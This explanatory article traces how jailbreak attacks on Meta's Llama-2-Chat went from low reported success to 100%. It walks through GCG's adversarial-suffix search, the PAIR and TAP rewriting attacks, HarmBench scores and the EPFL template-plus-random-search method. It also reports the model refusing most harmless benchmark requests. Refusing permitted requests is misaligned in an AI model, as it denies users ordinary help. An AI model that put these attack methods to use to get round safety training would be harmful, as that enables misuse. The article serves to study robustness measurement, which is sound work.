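# How Llama-2-Chat's reported jailbreak robustness was overturned by stronger attacks

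## Llama-2-Chat, jailbreaks and how attack success is measured

Llama-2-Chat is a family of chat models that Meta released in July 2023 in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Meta trained the models to refuse harmful requests, and for the nine months after their release researchers often cited them as hard to jailbreak. A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained model answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. In April 2024, three researchers at EPFL posted an attack that succeeded on all 50 of their test requests for each model size.

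In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) tested two attacks on the 7-billion-parameter model, using another 100 harmful requests. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), the best-known automated attack of the period, succeeded on 3% of the requests, while their own attack succeeded on 90% with the same system prompt and test for success. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) report the same two figures in *JailbreakBench*, but this isn't an independent check because Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion also worked on that benchmark.

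An attack success rate of 3% depends on the attack, the set of requests and how successes are counted, as well as on the model. The history of Llama-2-Chat's reputation consists largely of people changing one of these factors and getting a different number.

### How Meta trained the models to refuse

Meta first trained Llama 2 to predict text, using 2 trillion tokens (word fragments) from public sources. It chose not to remove toxic material from this text, partly because less heavily filtered models needed fewer examples to learn safe behavior later (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). The raw model could therefore produce harmful text, and Llama-2-Chat's refusals came from the training that followed.

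In the first stage of that training, annotators wrote prompts meant to draw out unsafe answers, along with the safe answers the model should give, and Meta trained the model on these pairs. Each prompt combined a risky topic, such as crime or unqualified medical advice, with a style of attack, like a false premise, misspelling, role play or switching to another language. The team stopped after a few thousand examples because the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the annotators'.

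Next came reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators wrote a provocative prompt, compared two answers from the model and picked the safer one. From these choices Meta trained a second model, the reward model, to give a score r(x, y) to an answer y to a prompt x. In its basic form the training minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where y_c is the answer the annotator chose, y_r the one the annotator rejected, and σ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The quantity shrinks as the chosen answer outscores the rejected one by more. Meta built separate reward models for safety and for helpfulness, since the two aims can conflict, and used the scores to improve the chat model. Mostly this meant sampling several answers to a prompt and training on the best. Only the 70-billion-parameter model did the sampling, and the smaller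 models learned from its best answers, so the three sizes share a good deal of their safety training.

The last safety technique was context distillation. Meta put a safety instruction in front of a provocative prompt, collected the model's more careful answer, and trained the model to give that answer without the instruction. Using this on every prompt made some answers vague and preachy, so Meta kept a distilled answer only where the safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

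More than 350 people also red-teamed the models, meaning that they tried to make them misbehave, and Meta used the results in further training. Over several rounds, the number of prompts that drew a violation from the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour, so a tester still succeeded about once every two hours.

Meta's claims for the result were fairly modest. Three raters scored each answer to roughly 2,000 adversarial prompts, and Llama-2-Chat's violation rate was comparable to or lower than those of ChatGPT and several open models. Touvron and colleagues warned that the prompt set was limited, the ratings were subjective and the content standards were probably biased in favor of their own models. On jailbreaks, they wrote that RLHF "may make the model more robust to jailbreak attempts". The attack styles they list are all ones a person might type. Their evaluation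 did not cover strings found by automated search, and the models' reputation against those attacks came from other people's tests.

The Llama-2-Chat models also refused some harmless requests. Chao and colleagues paired each harmful request in their benchmark with a harmless one on the same topic. The 7-billion-parameter model refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, while Vicuna, an open chat model with lighter safety training, refused 9%. Some of the models' apparent resistance to attack may have been a general tendency to refuse requests on certain subjects.

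Meta also supplied a default system prompt, text placed before the user's message that instructs the model to give helpful but safe answers and to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that this prompt makes jailbreaks harder, and they kept it for their attacks.

### Tokens, probabilities and levels of access

Llama 2 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. Given a sequence of tokens x_1, …, x_n, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The software around it picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. "Greedy" decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same input gives the same reply each time. Sampling picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how far the choice strays from the favorites. The probability of a whole reply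 of H tokens is the product of the steps:

$$p(x_{n+1}, \dots, x_{n+H} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(x_{n+i} \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n+i-1})$$

Researchers usually work with the logarithm of this number, the log-probability, which turns the product into a sum.

In a chat product, the model receives the system prompt, then the user's message, then a marker that its turn has begun. An attacker controls only the user's message. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) point out in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that this makes attacks harder, because the attacker cannot write the tokens immediately before the reply.

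Once a model starts a reply compliantly, it tends to continue that way. GCG, the attack introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), therefore searches for an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens added after the request that raises the probability of an agreeable opening such as "Sure, here is". A program can measure and increase this probability, so it serves as a concrete substitute for the vaguer goal of getting a harmful answer.

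An attack's efficiency depends on what the attacker can see. Someone with the model's weights can compute gradients, which GCG needs to estimate how each possible token swap would change the target probability. Someone who sees only log-probabilities can tell whether a swap helped, but has to guess which swaps to try. OpenAI's interface has offered log-probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each step since December 2023. Many users see only text. For that case, *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, an attack in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request, using at most 90 queries.

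Because Meta published Llama-2-Chat's weights, an attacker has full access to the model and can also retrain it or write the start of its reply. Jailbreak tests usually exclude these last two methods. Chao and colleagues, for example, do not let attackers change the system prompt or begin the reply. Within those rules, more access did not guarantee a better result. The EPFL attack used random search, which changes suffix tokens at random and keeps a change if it raises the log-probability of the target token. Its attack success rate was 90%, compared with 3% for GCG, which had more information about the model.

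### The attack success rate

The usual measure is the attack success rate, or ASR: the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeds. The phrase leaves a lot open, so it helps to write the parts out. Take a set D of requests R_1, …, R_n and a model M with settings φ, which include the system prompt and the decoding method. For each request R_i the attack A submits k prompts, P_{i,1} to P_{i,k}. A judge J looks at a response and the original request and returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Then

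$$\mathrm{ASR}_k(A, M_\varphi, D, J) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{1 \le j \le k} J\big(M_\varphi(P_{i,j}), R_i\big)$$

The maximum means that a request counts as broken if any of the k attempts worked. When k is 1 the score is "one-shot".

Measured attack success can depend heavily on the number of attempts allowed per request. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts will produce at least one success 63% of the time (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63), even though the model is no weaker than it was on the first attempt. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken comparing a one-shot score with a best-of-many score to a drug trial that compares two-year survival in one group with three-year survival in the other.

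Some papers do not take a maximum. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) defines the success rate for a request as the average over the attack's test cases. An attack that submits ten prompts for a request and succeeds with one would score 10% on that request by this formula and 100% by the one above.

The number of attempts, k, is also different from the budget, which is the computation an attack may use on a request. In the default configuration that Chao and colleagues ran, GCG takes 500 steps and tests 512 candidate suffixes at each, for a total of 256,000 model evaluations per request. If the researchers judge only the reply to the final suffix, k is still 1. Readers therefore can't tell from an ASR alone how much computation the attack was allowed.

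The judge can be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, a language model or a person, and judges disagree often enough to change a score substantially. Any judge's verdict is a proxy for whether the response is the sort of thing the developer wanted to prevent, which nobody can observe directly. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly treat the request set as a sample from all the harmful requests that a claim about "safety" is supposed to cover.

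Four request sets recur in the work on Llama-2-Chat:

- AdvBench, from Zou and colleagues, contains harmful instructions and, separately, harmful strings that the attacker must make the model reproduce exactly.
- The 50-request subset of AdvBench, which the PAIR researchers picked so that the requests would be distinct and varied, is the set on which the EPFL attack reached 100%.
- HarmBench has 510 requests, 400 in text and 110 that include an image, and reserves 410 of them for final testing.
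- JailbreakBench has 100 requests in ten categories of misuse, 55 of them new and the rest from AdvBench, HarmBench and a related competition.

### Why a failed attack proves little

Suppose that for some share V of the requests there is at least one permitted prompt that makes the model comply. V is what people usually have in mind when they ask how vulnerable a model is. No attack can break a request for which no such prompt exists, so

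$$\mathrm{ASR} \le V$$

for every attack, provided the judge does not count harmless replies as successes. (If the model samples its replies, one also has to decide how probable a harmful reply must be before a prompt counts.) A success settles the matter for its request, because the prompt is there for anyone to check. A failure shows only that one search procedure, with one budget, did not find such a prompt.

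There are more than 10^112 possible suffixes of 25 tokens, the length that Andriushchenko and colleagues used, and GCG's 256,000 evaluations would cover only a tiny fraction of them. A good search can succeed without covering much of the space, but when a search fails, we can't tell from the failure alone whether no working suffix exists or the search was poor.

Carlini and colleagues demonstrated the problem in June 2023, a month before Llama-2-Chat came out. They used brute-force search to construct cases where a working adversarial input was known to exist. The best text attacks then available failed to find it, and they concluded that these attacks were too weak for their failure to count as evidence of robustness. Soon after, Zou and colleagues tried to make Vicuna output exact harmful strings. AutoPrompt, an older search method, succeeded on 25% of the strings, while GCG succeeded on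 88%. Testing with AutoPrompt alone would therefore have underestimated Vicuna's vulnerability by at least 63 percentage points.

Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that the list of prompts and outputs is enough to prove an ASR of 100%, but any lower figure remains open to question unless someone proves mathematically that no attack can do better. They know of no useful proof of that kind for a leading language model. They also argue that a fixed set of attacks can never establish robustness, and that evaluators should use adaptive attacks, designed for the specific model or defense being tested and revised when they fail.

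However, this evidence is only as reliable as the judge, GPT-4. When the same researchers read through their results, they found that GPT-4 had wrongly counted around 20% of Claude 2.1's responses as successful attacks, compared with fewer than 5% for the other models. They also concede that a response with a perfect score may be of little use to a criminal.

A low ASR is still useful for answering some questions. Carlini and colleagues distinguish two reasons for attacking a model: to learn what real adversaries could do to it, and to learn how it behaves in the worst case. A 3% score for GCG is relevant to the first, since it suggests that someone who downloads the standard tool and runs it once will mostly fail, but it is almost irrelevant to the second. One working prompt refutes the claim that a model cannot be jailbroken, but showing that the model is weaker than another requires success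 rates obtained in the same way.

### The main papers in order

The main events happened in less than a year. Carlini and colleagues published their warning in June 2023. Meta released Llama-2-Chat in July, and the GCG paper came out later that month, with Llama-2-Chat among its targets. PAIR appeared in October. In February 2024, Mazeika and colleagues released HarmBench and used it to test 18 attacks on 33 models and defenses. JailbreakBench followed that spring. The EPFL attack came out in April 2024, though its paper did not appear at a conference until 2025. Chouldechova and colleagues published their critique of success-rate comparisons in January 2026, using Llama-2-Chat for several examples.

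## Tests of 2023 and early 2024 that found Llama-2-Chat robust

In July 2023 the paper that introduced GCG reported success rates of 56% to 88% against the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat, depending on the test. These rates were high, but the same attack scored 88% to 100% against Vicuna. Over the following months, other groups got much lower rates on Llama-2-Chat, both with GCG and with attacks that rewrite the request in ordinary language. The model's reputation for robustness grew out of these results.

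### How GCG builds a suffix

GCG starts with a harmful request, a suffix of 20 arbitrary tokens, and a target, which is the opening of a compliant reply. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou and colleagues used targets that agree to the request and then restate it. If the target is only an agreeable first word, the suffix can make that word likely by changing the subject, for instance by asking for a joke instead. A target that names the task makes this less likely.

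Write s for the suffix, x for the rest of the model's input and t_1, …, t_H for the tokens of the target. GCG tries to minimize the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p(t_1, \dots, t_H \mid x, s)$$

which is zero when the model is certain to begin with the target and grows as the target becomes less likely.

Changing one token of a 20-token suffix gives about 640,000 possible suffixes (20 positions times a vocabulary of 32,000). Running the model on all of them at every step would take far too long, so GCG uses gradients to shortlist them.

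Gradients describe small, smooth changes, and a token is either there or not. The way around this is to write each token as a "one-hot" vector, a list of 32,000 numbers with a 1 for the token in use and 0 everywhere else. The model's arithmetic works just as well on fractions, so one can calculate how the loss would respond if the entry for some other token rose slightly above 0. Call this gradient g_i for position i. The estimated effect of replacing the current token s_i with token v is then

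$$\mathcal{L}(s_{i \to v}) - \mathcal{L}(s) \approx g_{i,v} - g_{i,s_i}$$

The last term is the same for every v, so the most promising replacements at a position are the tokens with the most negative gradient entries. The estimate is rough, since a real swap is a jump all the way from 0 to 1. GCG therefore checks its candidates by running the model on them. With the settings that Zou and colleagues used, each step goes as follows:

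1. Compute the gradient at all 20 positions.
2. At each position, list the 256 tokens with the most negative entries. This gives 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Make 512 candidate suffixes. For each one, pick a position at random and then a token at random from that position's list.
4. Run the model on all 512 and compute their exact losses.
5. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss and start again from it.

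The search runs for 500 steps. Each step tests 512 candidates, which is a tenth of the shortlist and less than 0.1% of all single-token swaps. The algorithm takes the best candidate even if the current suffix was better, so the loss can rise between steps. Because each candidate changes only one token of the current suffix, two tokens that would help only in combination are hard to find.

AutoPrompt, which GCG extends, chooses one position in the suffix in advance and uses all 512 evaluations there, while GCG spreads them over the whole suffix.

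Zou and colleagues also built a version that searches for one suffix that works on many requests. It limits the length of each request's gradient so that no single request dominates, then adds up the gradients and losses, and otherwise proceeds as before. The search starts with one request and adds another each time the suffix works on all the current ones, up to 25. Zou and colleagues found that this worked better than starting with all the requests at once.

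### The original GCG results

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, keeping each model's default chat format. To make a model output AdvBench's exact strings, which are 3 to 44 tokens long, GCG used 20 tokens as the whole user message. For single instructions, it built a separate suffix for each of 100 harmful instructions. For the shared suffix, they ran the search once on 25 instructions, then tried the result on those 25 and on 100 others not used in the search.

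| Test | GCG on Vicuna | GCG on Llama-2-Chat | AutoPrompt on Llama-2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact strings | 88% | 57% | 3% |
| Single requests | 99% | 56% | 45% |
| Shared suffix, 25 training requests | 100% | 88% | 36% |
| Shared suffix, 100 held-out requests | 98% | 84% | 35% |

(Zou and colleagues give the 57% as 55% in one passage.) Two other search methods, PEZ and GBDA, had success rates of only 0% or 1% throughout the Llama-2-Chat tests. On single requests, AutoPrompt reached 95% on Vicuna, nearly matching GCG, but it trailed GCG by 11 points on Llama-2-Chat and by much more on the other tests. The difference between a good and a mediocre search was therefore much easier to see on the more robust model.

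Zou and colleagues describe the single-request attack on Llama-2-Chat as succeeding on "a vast majority of instances", which overstates a 56% success rate. That figure also depends on a crude scoring rule. They define success as a reasonable attempt at the task and note that judging this may take a human. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, followed their procedure and counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of about 30 phrases, including various apologies, "I cannot" and "illegal". Such a rule can count a rambling, useless reply as a success and a fully compliant reply that mentions the act is illegal as a failure, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 56%.

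The oddest result in the table is that the shared suffix worked so much better on Llama-2-Chat than the suffixes optimized for individual requests. One would expect the opposite, because an individual search needs a suffix that works on only one request, and it could have found any shared suffix that works on that request.

Anyone who compared the two columns in July 2023 could have seen that GCG's 56% score in the single-request test was well below the model's actual vulnerability. One 20-token suffix broke 84 of 100 held-out requests, so working suffixes of that length existed for at least 84% of them. The individual searches found a working suffix for only 56 of their 100 requests. The two sets of requests were different, but roughly 28 percentage points of the model's apparent robustness in the single-request test arose because the search failed to find working suffixes.

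Zou and colleagues do not explain the gap, so this explanation is inference. The gap may come from where each search starts. When the program adds a request to the shared search, the suffix already works on all the earlier ones and may need only small changes to work on the new one. An individual search always starts from arbitrary tokens, and on a hard request, where almost no single swap visibly helps at first, it may never make progress. Extra computation does not explain the gap. If both versions ran for 500 steps, as the paper states, the shared search used at most as many model evaluations per training request as the individual searches did, and none on the held-out requests.

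The AutoPrompt results count somewhat against this explanation. AutoPrompt also added requests one at a time, yet its success rate on Llama-2-Chat fell from 45% with individual suffixes to 36% with a shared one. Perhaps AutoPrompt was too weak to solve the early requests, so the program never added the later ones, but the paper does not report how many it added.

The difference may also be due to luck. The 56% comes from 100 separate searches, whereas the 88% and 84% both come from one suffix, and a second run might have produced a much worse one. Mazeika and colleagues later ran both versions for HarmBench and found the reverse. On the 7-billion-parameter model, individual suffixes scored 32.5% and shared ones 21.2%, and the gap was wider on the larger models. So the 84% is good evidence that a widely effective suffix exists for Llama-2-Chat, but it doesn't show that GCG reliably finds one.

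Zou and colleagues did not present Llama-2-Chat as robust. They pointed out that developers mostly train models to withstand people who try to trick them by hand, and suspected that automated attacks "may render many existing alignment mechanisms insufficient". They noticed that newer commercial models, especially Claude 2, were harder to break with suffixes found on Vicuna. But they warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's replies, and attacks found on a model's imitator tend to work unusually well on the original.

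### Attacks that rewrite the request

PAIR uses a second language model, the attacker, to rewrite the request. After each attempt, the attacker receives the target's reply and a judge's score, writes down what to improve, and tries again. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* describes three sets of instructions for the attacker, which suggest role play, logical argument or appeals to authority. The researchers ran 30 conversations per request, each with at most three attempts, because most successes came in the first or second attempt and long conversations tended to get stuck.

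The first tests used the 50-request subset of AdvBench, with GPT-4 as the judge. PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat and GCG on 54%, according to Andriushchenko and colleagues' table of earlier scores. In the July 2024 revision of their paper, the PAIR researchers switched to the 100 JailbreakBench requests, a different judge and a stronger attacker model. PAIR then succeeded on 4% of requests to Llama-2-Chat and GCG on 2%, compared with 88% and 56% on Vicuna-13B.

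GCG's reported success rate against Llama-2-Chat fell from 54% in October 2023 to 2% in July 2024, although the model had not changed. A reader who saw only the later version would think Meta's training gave much more protection than the earlier one suggested.

In December 2023, *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues) extended PAIR into a method called TAP. In each round, the attacker writes four variations of every current prompt. An evaluator model deletes those that are no longer requests for the same information, and the target answers the rest. The ten highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round, for up to ten rounds. An attack counts as successful only if GPT-4 scores it 10 out of 10.

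The branching helped a great deal on most models. Against GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of the 50 AdvBench requests and PAIR on 60%. Against Llama-2-Chat 7B, TAP succeeded on 4% and PAIR on 0%. Mehrotra and colleagues took GCG's 54% from the PAIR paper instead of running the attack again, so the figure in both papers comes from one measurement.

With 50 requests, a 4% success rate means two successes, and numbers this small vary from run to run. In the same paper, Mehrotra and colleagues repeated the test after placing a filter, Llama Guard, behind each target to replace harmful replies with refusals. Such a filter can only remove successes, yet PAIR's rate on Llama-2-Chat rose from 0% to 4%, while TAP's fell from 4% to 0%. The results show that both attacks usually fail against this model, but not which one is better.

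Prompts that had worked on other models also failed on Llama-2-Chat. Mehrotra and colleagues tried the TAP and PAIR prompts that had succeeded against Vicuna, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo, and the GCG prompts that had succeeded against Vicuna. None of the 285 worked. Many of the same prompts did transfer between the other models. For example, 34 of the 42 TAP prompts that broke GPT-4-Turbo also broke GPT-4o.

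Hand-written jailbreaks did no better. The PAIR researchers tested ten of the most popular templates from a public collection. Each template places any request in a fixed scenario, usually one in which the model plays a character without rules. The researchers chose the most successful templates, so the comparison favored them. The average success rate was 56% on Vicuna, 20% on GPT-3.5 and 0% on Llama-2-Chat.

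Meta's training probably explains a good part of this. It covered role play, and PAIR's role-play instructions alone produced 82 of its 88 successes on Vicuna, so Llama-2-Chat had been trained against the attack's most productive strategy. This protection is a real achievement, and it would matter to anyone worried about ordinary users copying prompts from a website.

The PAIR paper drew a broader conclusion from the low scores on Llama-2 and Claude, attributing them to "the success of the extensive safety fine-tuning" and naming the two families as the state of the art in safety alignment. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the remark about fine-tuning almost word for word, well over a year after the EPFL attack had reached 100%. Even Andriushchenko and colleagues, who carried out that attack, open their paper by observing that the Llama-2-Chat and Claude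 models "maintain high robustness against existing attacks". Their statement is accurate because "existing" limits it to the attacks known at the time, but without that word a reader could easily take it as a claim about the models themselves.

### HarmBench

By early 2024, these figures were difficult to compare. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different test set-ups in earlier papers, and few papers had tested the same attacks. HarmBench was their attempt to standardize the tests. It covered 18 attacks, drawn from 12 papers, and 33 models, 24 of which had public weights.

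Of its 400 text requests, 200 are "standard" requests like those in AdvBench. Another 100 are "contextual" requests, which include a passage of text, such as a profile of a person, and ask for something harmful that uses it. The remaining 100 ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text. The models reply by greedy decoding up to a fixed length. An attack counts as a success if the model attempts the harmful task, even if it does so badly, such as by writing code with bugs, because the aim is to measure refusals separately from the model's skill.

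Mazeika and colleagues judged replies to the standard and contextual requests with a version of Llama-2-Chat 13B that they had retrained as a classifier. On a set of 600 replies, its labels agreed with human labels 93% of the time, compared with 70% for a method that looks for refusal phrases. For copyrighted text, they used a program that checks whether the reply contains the passage.

These are the results for some of the attacks, in percent, over all 400 text requests:

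| Attack | Llama-2-Chat 7B | Llama-2-Chat 13B | Llama-2-Chat 70B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, one suffix per request | 32.5 | 30.0 | 37.5 | 65.5 |
| GCG, shared suffix | 21.2 | 11.3 | 10.8 | 61.5 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.3 | 16.3 | 20.5 | 56.3 |
| PAIR | 9.3 | 15.0 | 14.5 | 53.5 |
| TAP | 9.3 | 14.2 | 13.3 | 51.0 |
| Hand-written templates | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 39.0 |
| The request alone | 0.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 24.3 |

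The 16 attacks on text models had an average success rate of 8.4% against both Llama-2-Chat 7B and 13B and 10.4% against the 70B model, compared with 43% against Vicuna 7B. Mazeika and colleagues report that the two smaller Llama-2-Chat models had the lowest averages of any open model. They write that the family had been "the most robust models to GCG" before their work, and recommend it as a strong baseline for developing attacks.

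Claude 2 scored lower still on the attacks the researchers could run against it. But its interface included filters they could not switch off, and they could not run GCG on it directly without its weights.

HarmBench is the best evidence for Llama-2-Chat's robustness from this period. It used far more requests than the PAIR and TAP papers, used the same judge for every model, and found that robustness varied a lot between model families but hardly at all between sizes of the same family. Attacks as dissimilar as AutoPrompt and PAIR did worse on Llama-2-Chat than on Vicuna, so the difference can't be due to one method. Hand-written templates didn't help, and on the two larger Llama-2-Chat models they worked slightly less often, on average, than making the request directly.

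GCG's success rate varied widely by type of request, though. Its 32.5% average on the 7B model combines 34.5% on standard requests, 58% on contextual ones and 3% on copyright ones. On the 70B model, the contextual figure was 68%. Contextual requests make up a quarter of the benchmark, and Mazeika and colleagues consider them more worrying because a search engine can't easily answer them. On these requests, an off-the-shelf attack succeeded more often than not against the model family with the best scores.

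The copyright requests lower every model's average attack success rate. GCG succeeded on only 2% of them against Vicuna 7B, which resisted very little else. A model can fail to reproduce a book because it hasn't memorized the text, so a low success rate on these requests isn't evidence that the model's refusals work.

Some of the attacks were also weaker than the versions their inventors had tested. To save money, Mazeika and colleagues replaced the commercial models that several attacks rely on with an open one, Mixtral, and they acknowledge that this can make the attacks less effective. For HarmBench, they also used a simplified version of an attack that rephrases requests with persuasion techniques, because its inventors had not released the model that does the rephrasing. The simplified version had a 2.7% success rate on Llama-2-Chat 7B, while the inventors had reported 92% within ten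 attempts.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Every attack described so far would have a 0% success rate against a model that refused every message. These tests contain only harmful requests, so they would not show that the model also refuses harmless ones. How a model responds to harmless requests is therefore part of the evidence about why it resists attacks.

Llama-2-Chat 7B refused most of the harmless requests in JailbreakBench. If it tended to refuse based on topic, that would help explain why PAIR and TAP did so badly against it. Both attacks change the story around a request but keep the request itself, and TAP even uses an evaluator to discard prompts that have drifted off topic. A convincing story about fiction or research can fool a model that responds to a user's apparent purpose, but not one that refuses because of the topic. On this reading, Llama-2-Chat's low scores under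 PAIR and TAP come partly from rather blunt caution, which also led it to refuse ordinary users' harmless requests.

The HarmBench results on contextual requests fit this idea. Much of the harm in those requests lies in the accompanying text and less in the wording of the instruction, and GCG succeeded on them far more often than on standard requests. However, when simply asked, Vicuna also complied with more of the contextual requests (52%) than the standard ones (21.5%), so contextual requests may just be harder for any model to recognize as harmful.

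Blunt refusal can't fully explain the robustness either. GCG leaves the request unchanged, including its alarming words, and adds tokens after it. The shared suffix in the original paper got past the refusal on 84% of held-out requests, so it could override whatever triggered the refusals without hiding the topic. The model also answered a sizeable minority of the harmless questions, so it was not refusing on topic alone.

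### Ranking models and bounding the worst case

Mazeika and colleagues thought a fixed list of attacks was not enough to test filters and other defenses built around a model. Such defenses need adaptive attacks, because without them it is hard to tell whether a defense is robust or just poorly tested. For defenses inside the model, such as safety training, they thought robustness could be established more easily with "a pre-existing battery of attacks".

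There is a reasonable case for testing every model against the same fixed list of attacks. If researchers had designed a separate attack for each of the 33 models, the results would have reflected how hard they worked on each one. A fixed list treats all the models alike and lets other people repeat the test, which is very useful for choosing between two models or checking whether a new training method improves on an old one.

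But the distinction between the two kinds of defense is weak. Safety training, like a filter, can have weaknesses specific to one model, and a list of attacks developed on other models will find them only by chance. HarmBench's figures show that even the ranking of models by robustness depends on the attacks used. GCG succeeded 32.5% of the time against Llama-2-Chat 7B and 5.5% of the time against R2D2, a model that the HarmBench team had trained specifically against GCG. For TAP, the figures were 9.3% and 60.8%.

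The average over attacks is an even less suitable guide to the worst case. Let ASR_a be the success rate of attack a, let there be m attacks, and let V again be the share of requests for which some working prompt exists. Leaving aside mistakes by the judge,

$$V \;\ge\; \max_a \mathrm{ASR}_a \;\ge\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{a=1}^{m} \mathrm{ASR}_a$$

In HarmBench, the most successful attack on Llama-2-Chat 7B had a success rate of 32.5%, and the average across attacks was 8.4%. HarmBench's averaging over prompts can only lower these figures, so both are still lower bounds on the share of requests that could be broken. The benchmark shows that at least about a third of the requests were breakable, but it does not show whether the rest were. Adding a weak attack to the list would lower the average and make every model look safer without any change to the models.

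The 18 attacks came from a dozen papers but were less varied than their number suggests. Three were versions of GCG, two were versions of TAP, which itself grew out of PAIR, and one was the plain request with no attack added. Resisting most of them is probably some evidence that a model would resist similar attacks. But there was no reason to expect the next attack to be similar, since its designers could see which models had survived and work on those.

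Computing time also limited how hard anyone tried to break the model. The PAIR researchers found that GCG with its default settings took 1.8 hours per request on a high-end graphics processor, while PAIR took 34 seconds. Mazeika and colleagues put GCG at 20 minutes per test case on a 7-billion-parameter model. Even at 20 minutes each, one pass over 400 requests takes about 133 hours of processor time per model. It's understandable that most groups ran GCG once with the published settings and reported the results.

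The PAIR researchers credited Llama-2's safety training for their attack's low score against it, but recognized that they might not have tried hard enough. They listed the score among the attack's limitations and wrote that such models "may require greater manual involvement", for example changes to PAIR's templates or settings. Mazeika and colleagues deliberately left this work out of HarmBench because they wanted to know how attacks perform "without substantial manual adjustment".

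## The adaptive random search attack, step by step

HarmBench excluded attacks that a person had adjusted for a particular model. Andriushchenko and colleagues relied on such adjustments, starting with a simple attack and adding to it when it failed against a model. For Llama-2-Chat, they placed the request in a long hand-written template and used random search to find a suffix, starting the search from a suffix taken from an easier request. This attack succeeded on all 50 requests in the AdvBench subset against the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, with GPT-4 as the judge.

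Most of the ingredients were familiar by then. People had been sharing hand-written templates online for more than a year, and GCG had shown that a suffix could jailbreak a model. The search had a forerunner too. *PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) cites a December 2023 report by Andriushchenko in which simple hill climbing, without gradients, worked as a jailbreak.

### The template and the system prompt

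The template steers the model towards starting its reply with agreement instead of refusing. Andriushchenko and colleagues tuned the template on another model before using it on Llama-2-Chat, and fitted a different part of the attack to Meta's models.

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) shows the layout most clearly, in its own version of the attack. The prompt begins with the first part of the template, followed by the harmful request, the suffix, and the template's closing instructions. GCG instead puts the suffix at the end of the user's message.

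Meta's default system prompt stayed on throughout because the researchers used version 0.2.23 of FastChat, a package that assembles the chat format. That version inserts the system prompt, but version 0.2.36 does not. The researchers warned about this on 6 April 2024 in a note on the page for the attack's code, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces. Anyone who ran the code with the newer version would have attacked an easier target, probably without noticing.

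### How the random search works

Let s be the suffix, R the request, and P(R, s) the full prompt with the template around both. The search tries to maximize

$$f(s) = \log p\big(t_1 \mid P(R, s)\big)$$

where t_1 is a single target token, such as "Sure", in the first position of the model's reply. GCG's loss covers a whole opening sentence, so this is a simpler objective. The search goes as follows:

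1. Put the request and a 25-token suffix into the template, run the model, and record f(s).
2. Pick a random position in the suffix and replace a few neighboring tokens with random ones.
3. Run the model again. If f(s) went up, keep the change. Otherwise go back to the previous suffix.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to 10,000 times.
5. If the attack has still failed, start again with a new run, up to 10 runs in all.

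Nothing in this procedure uses the model's weights directly. The attacker needs only one number per attempt.

It seems odd that blind guessing could compete with a method that knows which swaps look promising. Part of the answer is how often each method gets to change the suffix. GCG spends 512 evaluations to choose a single change, so in 10,000 evaluations it would complete 19 steps, fewer than the number of tokens in its suffix. Random search keeps any improvement as soon as it finds one. If a fraction q of random changes help, it improves the suffix about once every 1/q evaluations. It therefore moves more often than GCG whenever

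$$q > \frac{1}{512} \approx 0.2\%$$

If q is 1%, 10,000 evaluations would give about 100 improvements. GCG's steps are usually better, since each is the best of 512 candidates from a gradient-based shortlist, and q presumably shrinks as the suffix improves. Still, gradients are less of an advantage than they sound if every step then takes hundreds of evaluations.

The acceptance rule also determines the shape of the convergence curves, which plot progress against the number of iterations. Within one run, the target's log-probability never falls. It stays flat while the guesses fail and jumps when one succeeds, whereas GCG's loss can get worse from one step to the next. Averaged over many requests, the jumps become the fairly steady progress that Andriushchenko and colleagues describe. A request counts as a failure until its suffix makes the model comply, so a search can improve the log-probability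 for thousands of iterations without raising the ASR.

A likely first token doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. When Boreiko and colleagues ran the attack on Google's Gemma-7B with Llama 2's safety prompt in front, the search raised the target token's probability fairly quickly, but the model often refused immediately after producing it. Their success rate was 46% on Gemma, against 82% on Llama-2-Chat 7B, where optimizing the first token was usually enough to get a harmful reply.

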